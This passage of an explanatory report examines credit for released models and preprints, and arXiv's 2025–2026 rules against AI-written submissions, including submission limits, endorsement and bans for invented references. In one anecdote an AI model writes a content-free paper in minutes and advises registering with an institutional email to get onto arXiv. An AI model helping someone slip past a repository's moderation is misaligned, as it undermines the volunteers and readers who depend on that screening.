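The copyright notice that comes with wav2vec 2.0 doesn't fill these gaps, because it names Facebook and not the researchers.

Citations and downloads distribute credit differently. Researchers may get wav2vec 2.0 from Facebook, PyTorch or Hugging Face, or use a volunteer's Turkish version, but they will probably all cite the original paper. Downloads are spread across these sites and versions. The volunteer's page may show thousands of downloads while the volunteer receives no citations.

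Downloads are a poor measure of ColabFold's use, because most people run it in a notebook that fetches the model for them. The number of predictions, already over 400,000 in 2021, is closer to actual use, but it can't be converted into citations either, because one paper can depend on many predictions, as the ColabFold paper did. Other users predict one protein, find that their idea was wrong and never write a paper. The share of either tool's users who cite it is unknown.

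Authors who release code seem to benefit, but the benefit usually goes to their paper. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* found an acceptance rate of 44% for papers that came with code or data, compared with 33% for papers that didn't. The French study found that publications whose authors shared software had 13.5% more citations. An earlier study by the same researchers had found no clear gain from sharing code, while other groups had found as much as three times the citations, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Careful researchers may also be more likely both to share their code and to write good papers, which could explain the link.

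Such gains go mostly to the people who wrote the paper and released the code with it, and much less to someone who joins two years later to keep the software working after an update.

### What counts towards a job or a promotion?

Some of the fifteen people Zhou and colleagues interviewed thought preprints helped with applications for jobs and PhD places, but five complained that preprints often count for little in tenure decisions, grant reviews and other academic evaluations. Both views can be right, because a company hiring an engineer can read the preprint and ask about it at the interview, while a university committee comparing people from many fields may look first for papers that have passed review.

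A preprint can still help indirectly, because committees look at citations. One participant put a workshop paper on arXiv because the workshop didn't publish its papers, and it was cited more than anything she had published at prestigious conferences or in journals. Another participant, however, wanted people to find the reviewed versions of her papers, but said that Google Scholar favoured the arXiv ones.

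Attitudes to preprints also depend on the field. One student's former supervisor, with a background in chemistry, saw little value in them and cared about publication in a prestigious peer-reviewed venue. Committees with members from several sciences may include some people who value preprints and others who don't.

In some countries, even a paper at a leading conference may not count towards promotion. Several researchers from the Global South told Pranav and colleagues that their universities promote people for journal articles, especially in journals listed in Scopus, a large commercial database of publications. One from India said that professors had discouraged students from submitting to conferences for this reason. Another, from Latin America, suggested that ACL get its conference papers listed in Scopus so that they would count. For these researchers, where a paper is published matters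 more than whether it was posted before review.

Researchers from countries with few ACL papers may gain less from the attention preprints can bring. In one survey, 7 of the 12 respondents from countries with the fewest ACL papers did nothing to promote their work, compared with 5 of the 48 from countries with the most. Twelve people are too few for a reliable percentage, but some interviewees gave plausible reasons for not promoting theirs. A researcher with a small network gets little response on social media, and one participant mentioned the fear of hostile replies.

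Neither study examined how committees treat models and software or followed real hiring or promotion decisions. The Computing Research Association was already telling committees in 1999 that a working system can convey ideas better than an article. This advice shows that computer scientists wanted committees to believe this, and perhaps that many committees didn't.

Developers can get credit for a tool by writing a paper about it. One reviewer saw little new science in ColabFold, but *Nature Methods* published it because it was so useful, and the team gained a paper that users can cite and committees can count. Writing a paper is harder for someone who has moved another group's model to a new library or repaired its code, since there may be no new result to write about.

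## Who filters preprints now that AI helps to write them?

Posting a preprint can bring a researcher citations, a dated claim to an idea and perhaps a job. Until recently, the work of writing papers limited how many a researcher could post, but AI has removed much of that work. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel (2026) describes giving a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, a few earlier papers and an outline of the research process. The agent produced a plausible submission after a few hours on a machine with graphics processors.

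arXiv's volunteer moderators are usually the first people to decide whether such a paper goes online. They are struggling to keep up, and since autumn 2025 arXiv has introduced several rules to reduce their work. Two of these rules make some authors pass peer review before they can post a preprint.

### How fast are submissions growing?

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
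| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The 2025 figure is from Singh (2025), who interviewed arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg. The others are from Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its newest rule. Submissions doubled in the eight years to September 2024, growing about 10% a year, and almost doubled again in the next two, growing about 40% a year. The papers submitted in September 2026 also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

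arXiv's category for artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold in those two years, according to Avasthi (2026). Gault (2026), reporting for the news site 404 Media, gives the sixfold increase for computer science as a whole, but that hardly fits the totals. Unless other subjects shrank, computer science could have made up no more than 19% of submissions in September 2024, and its real share was almost certainly larger.

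### Why can't the moderators keep up?

A moderator typically spends about a minute on a paper. At that speed, 40,363 papers a month take about 670 hours, which arXiv's hundreds of volunteers could manage between them, but many papers now need more than a minute.

Ginsparg described the old method to Singh as "the one look approximation to peer review". A moderator who knows a subject can often see at a glance whether the authors know it too. For example, if a paper announces that Einstein was wrong without mentioning any of the work that supports him, the moderator can see there is a problem without finding the mistake.

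AI-written papers often pass that glance. The abstract and any single paragraph may look reasonable, but a reader who follows the argument finds whole steps missing. Some papers make large claims in the introduction and never return to them. If noticing this took ten minutes, and moderators had to read every paper that carefully, September's submissions would have needed about 6,700 hours. The real increase is smaller because many papers are still easy to judge, but the work can grow much faster than the number of papers.

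arXiv's rejection rates have risen, and the number of papers it holds back for a closer look has risen faster, according to CERN Courier (2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that even good papers can be delayed for days or weeks.

arXiv was already short of people before AI-written papers became common. In early 2022, Scientific American reported that it had about 200 moderators for roughly 150 categories and money for only a handful of staff to help them. On 1 July 2026, arXiv left Cornell University, its home for 25 years, and became an independent nonprofit, as its *latest news* page records. Independence gives arXiv more responsibility for its own budget, but doesn't by itself pay for staff or produce volunteers.

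Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured one kind of error that moderators miss: references to publications that don't exist. Ginsparg was among the researchers. They searched databases for 111 million references from three preprint servers and a collection of journal articles. Some references had failed to match anything even before people used AI to write papers, for instance because the source was obscure. The researchers therefore counted only the increase since then:

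invented references = references with no match − the number expected from the earlier rate

Papers posted on arXiv in August 2025 contained an estimated 3,353 invented references, or about 0.39% of all their references. Papers that moderators had rejected contained them at 4.5 times the rate of accepted papers, so moderation filters out some careless work. But 78.8% of the invented references still got through. arXiv doesn't ask moderators to check reference lists, so this is a poor measure of how well they do their job. The figures do show that passing moderation is weak evidence that a paper's authors checked it.

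### What has arXiv changed?

On 31 October 2025, arXiv became stricter about computer-science review articles, which summarise the research on a topic, and position papers, which argue for an opinion. Authors must now prove that a journal or conference has accepted the paper after peer review. arXiv will probably reject papers submitted without that proof, The Decoder reported. arXiv complained that many review articles it received were "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to 404 Media.

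On 21 January 2026, arXiv stopped letting new authors qualify with an academic email address alone. They now also need an endorsement from someone who already posts there. Ginsparg had seen how easily people could get around the old rule. On a hiking trip, his son asked an AI model how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, the model produced a professional-looking paper with no real content, suggested arXiv, and advised registering with an institutional email address.

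In May 2026, Dietterich announced a one-year arXiv ban for authors who submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what an AI model had written. The evidence could be an invented reference or a leftover comment from the model, such as an instruction to replace made-up figures with real results. Authors may still use AI if they disclose it. According to Dietterich's statement, quoted by 404 Media, banned authors can post new papers on arXiv after the year ends only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them.

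arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier in July. arXiv would require prior peer review only in some cases, depending on the reason for the ban, and would usually drop the requirement after three papers. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be on the paper. It wouldn't ban thousands of physicists for one bad paper, but would rely on their collaboration to find and punish the person who posted it.

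Since 1 October 2026, each person can submit only two papers per calendar month, across all subjects. They can also have no more than three active submissions, a limit that dates from 2024, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user who summarised the rules. A rejected paper counts towards the monthly limit, but a paper that the author withdraws before it goes online doesn't. The limit applies to the person who uploads a paper, not to the co-authors. Revised versions have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version.

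Under the October 2025 rule and the penalty after a ban, papers that could once go on arXiv before peer review must now pass it first. A computer scientist who writes a survey of speech models, for example, has to get it through review, which may take months, before posting it. Readers can still get a free copy from arXiv, but they have to wait longer for it.

These rules also send work to conferences and journals that are themselves short of experienced people. Their reviewers may not catch what moderators miss. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Venues that check every reference, as ICLR did in 2026, should catch more of them.

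None of the rules cover code or weights. Someone whom arXiv has banned can still upload a model to Hugging Face the same day.

### Were review articles the right target?

arXiv gave no figures when it restricted review articles and position papers. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tried to supply them. They used a language model to sort papers into two groups, counting position papers as reviews, and then estimated how many in each group were AI-written. They mostly had only titles and abstracts to go on.

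Elazar and Antoniak used two detectors, Alpha and Pangram. Alpha uses the adjectives in a large group of texts to estimate what share of the texts AI wrote. It wrongly detected AI in 13.1% of computer-science review papers from 2020–2022, before ChatGPT had spread, so they corrected its later results. Pangram classifies each text separately and wrongly flagged none of the older papers they tested. The table gives the estimated share of computer-science papers that were AI-written.

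| Papers | Detector | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and position papers | Alpha, corrected | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Other papers | Alpha, corrected | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Reviews and position papers | Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

arXiv was right that reviews are more likely than other papers to be AI-written. Both detectors flagged a higher share of reviews, although they gave different estimates of how common AI-written papers were in 2025. The corrected Alpha estimates for the whole period are that 21.4% of reviews and 14.0% of other papers were AI-written.

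But most papers aren't reviews. If arXiv received 100 reviews and 900 other papers, AI would have written about 21 of the reviews and 126 of the others at those rates. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that the real ratio in computer science is similar, with almost six AI-written papers of other kinds for every AI-written review. Even if arXiv had turned away every review, it would have kept about six out of seven AI-written papers.

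This is a good reason not to expect the rule to solve the problem, but it doesn't show that the rule was pointless. The detectors look for AI wording and can't tell whether a paper is any good. A researcher who isn't fluent in English may use AI to polish the abstract of an excellent paper. arXiv was complaining about reviews with hardly any content, which may be especially easy to mass-produce. Nazarovets (2026) argues in *Review Articles Generative AI and the Remaking of Scholarly Infrastructure* that AI can most easily imitate reviews that follow a template and merely describe earlier work. Judging the rule properly would require knowing how much of the moderators' time such reviews took.

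The rule also affects some subjects far more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 49.2% of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category, but only 2.4% in computer vision. Researchers who study the ethics of technology may do much of their original work in papers that a moderator would class as position papers. But Computers and Society also had the highest rate of AI-written papers among the ten categories in the study, at 20.2%, so arXiv had the most reason to worry about it.

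### Is the monthly limit fair?

Prachee Avasthi, who promotes the use of preprints, objects that the monthly limit ties how much science people can share to how much time volunteers have to check it. Researchers who use AI to run analyses overnight may legitimately finish more work, and they would reach the limit first. Avasthi had the AI model Claude organise her complaints into a draft of her own post, argued with it and revised the parts she disagreed with.

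Two papers a month is 24 a year, more than most researchers write, so the limit will rarely affect someone who posts at a steady pace. It is more of a problem for people who finish several papers together. Avasthi mentions a laboratory with three papers from two years of work, and a student posting the chapters of a thesis. The laboratory's members can take turns submitting, but the student may have no co-authors to share the submissions with. A researcher who has to wait for the next month could also lose the credit for being first.

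arXiv set out its reasons when it announced the limit. Boboris explains that before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to cause trouble, and moderators restricted those who did. AI has made it unclear how many papers a person can reasonably produce, so arXiv introduced one limit for everybody while it improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Dietterich added that a relatively small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time with low-quality papers, which was unfair to everyone else.

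Avasthi says arXiv should then restrict those authors. She also points out that arXiv hasn't said what must happen before it lifts the limit.

The limit's effect depends on who is submitting the additional papers. It will stop most of them if they come from a few people submitting ten a month each, but none if they come from thousands of newcomers submitting one each. Boboris mentions a sharp rise in submissions per author at open repositories, which supports the limit. But in 2025 Ginsparg told Singh that the surge came mainly from new submitters, and for them the endorsement rule is a better remedy. Both explanations may be partly right, and a count of submissions per account would show how much each contributes.

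People may also get around the limit. telescoper (2026), who writes a blog about astronomy, expects large collaborations to have different members submit their papers. Avasthi thinks paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fake or worthless papers, could do the same. But each new account would need an endorsement, so this should be harder for a mill than for a real collaboration.

Avasthi disagrees with arXiv more fundamentally about what a preprint is for. arXiv asks for work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared". Avasthi wants researchers to post a single figure with its data, or an experiment that led nowhere, if it might help somebody else. Yann LeCun's 2009 plan was closer to her view, but it relied on readers to ignore bad papers, whereas someone at arXiv has to look at them before readers do.

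### Can arXiv enforce the ban?

An invented reference is convenient evidence that authors didn't check the AI's output, because anyone can look it up. Dietterich argued that if authors clearly haven't checked that output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who campaigns for honest research, welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills.

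Strict enforcement would affect many other people too. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are spread across many papers, with few in each. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 points for papers in which at least half had no match. Most of these authors probably accepted a few suggestions from an AI model without checking them. On arXiv, they had also published 62% fewer earlier papers than people who wrote comparable papers, so many of those at risk of a ban would be beginners.

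Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can deal with so many cases. Thousands of papers with invented references may appear there every year, and staff would have to judge each one and answer any appeal. If they pursue only a few, other authors will have little to fear.

Proving that a particular reference is invented is also harder than estimating how many are. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the papers in their four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) contrasts this with a study in *The Lancet*, which looked at a similar number of papers and found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 of them. The studies covered different papers and periods, so both totals may be reasonable. But arXiv can't use Zhao and colleagues' method to decide which authors to ban, because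 some of the unmatched references are ordinary errors or real sources missing from the databases.

In 2026, ICLR needed at least three people to check each suspicious paper, and arXiv now receives twice as many papers in a month as ICLR received that year. arXiv uses a program to find suspicious papers, and readers can report any that get through, but people still have to judge them.

Authors can also avoid a ban by running a reference checker before they submit. This would give readers better reference lists, but it would also remove evidence of carelessness in the rest of the paper. A real reference may still not support the claim it accompanies, which is much harder for programs to detect. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv has plenty of possible tools, but testing them and putting them into use is hard because AI models and their users soon adapt.

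The ban may still make some people more careful. A machine-learning researcher who is banned from arXiv for a year loses one of the main ways to reach readers, and may not want to take even a small risk of that. A ban matters much less to someone who joined only to post one worthless paper.

### What else could filter the papers?

Avasthi wants arXiv to ask for a record of the work instead of limiting the number of papers. Authors would attach their raw data, code and earlier versions, and a program would check whether the statistics in the paper follow from the data. Papers with a good record would go online quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. This could work well in machine learning, where many authors already release their code, although some experiments cost too much to repeat. However, an AI agent that had really run a trivial experiment would have a perfect record of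 it. The check would find papers that aren't based on real work, but moderators would still have to deal with many correct papers that add very little.

Ginsparg has been testing programs that look for signs of AI writing, such as unusual patterns in common words. They are meant to pick out papers for a person to read, since many authors use AI harmlessly.

Other proposals would change the journals and conferences. TMLR, a rolling journal, accepts submissions all year, so reviewers don't all get their papers in the same week. It asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, but it doesn't require a major advance. A rolling journal still needs someone to review every paper, though, and Raffel reports that TMLR now limits how many papers an author can submit each year.

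The NeurIPS Journal Track presents papers that journals have already accepted, so the conference does not have to review them again. The track also removes one of the main reasons for choosing a conference over a journal, but it is tiny. At four reviews per paper, its 88 papers in 2026 would have needed about 350 reviews, compared with more than 120,000 for the ordinary submissions.

Raffel suggests three new kinds of venue and lists them roughly in decreasing order of ridiculousness.

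The first is a journal that accepts only handwritten papers with hand-drawn graphs, and perhaps appears only in print. People could still copy out an AI-written paper, even a nonsensical one, but most would find it too tedious. The idea is half a joke, but it would shift the extra work from volunteers to authors. It would also shut out people who can't write by hand.

The second is a fully automatic journal, in which an AI system would review each paper and decide within minutes. Authors would pay a small fee to cover the cost and discourage mass submissions. Raffel thinks acceptance could show that a paper meets the most basic requirements. But authors with access to a similar system could keep revising a paper until it passed, without improving the research. Developers usually defend AI reviewers by showing that they agree with human ones, which Raffel considers a debatable achievement.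 When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, each rejected about half of those the other accepted, so agreement with people is not a demanding standard. Something similar to the automatic journal already exists. Nazarovets mentions a preprint server, which *Science* reported on in 2025, that welcomes papers written and reviewed by AI.

The third is a conference that takes no submissions. Its committee would invite people who had published influential work in the past year or so, and committee members would check one another's nominations. Speakers could present their current research as well as the work that got them invited. Other researchers would already have had time to try the results, so the committee could consider how a model had performed in use instead of trying to predict it. The conference would also not need reviewers for thousands of submissions. But committee members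 can nominate only people whose work they have noticed, which would favour well-known laboratories, and an unknown researcher would have no way to apply. Papers would also still need checking when they first appeared, a year or so before the invitations went out.
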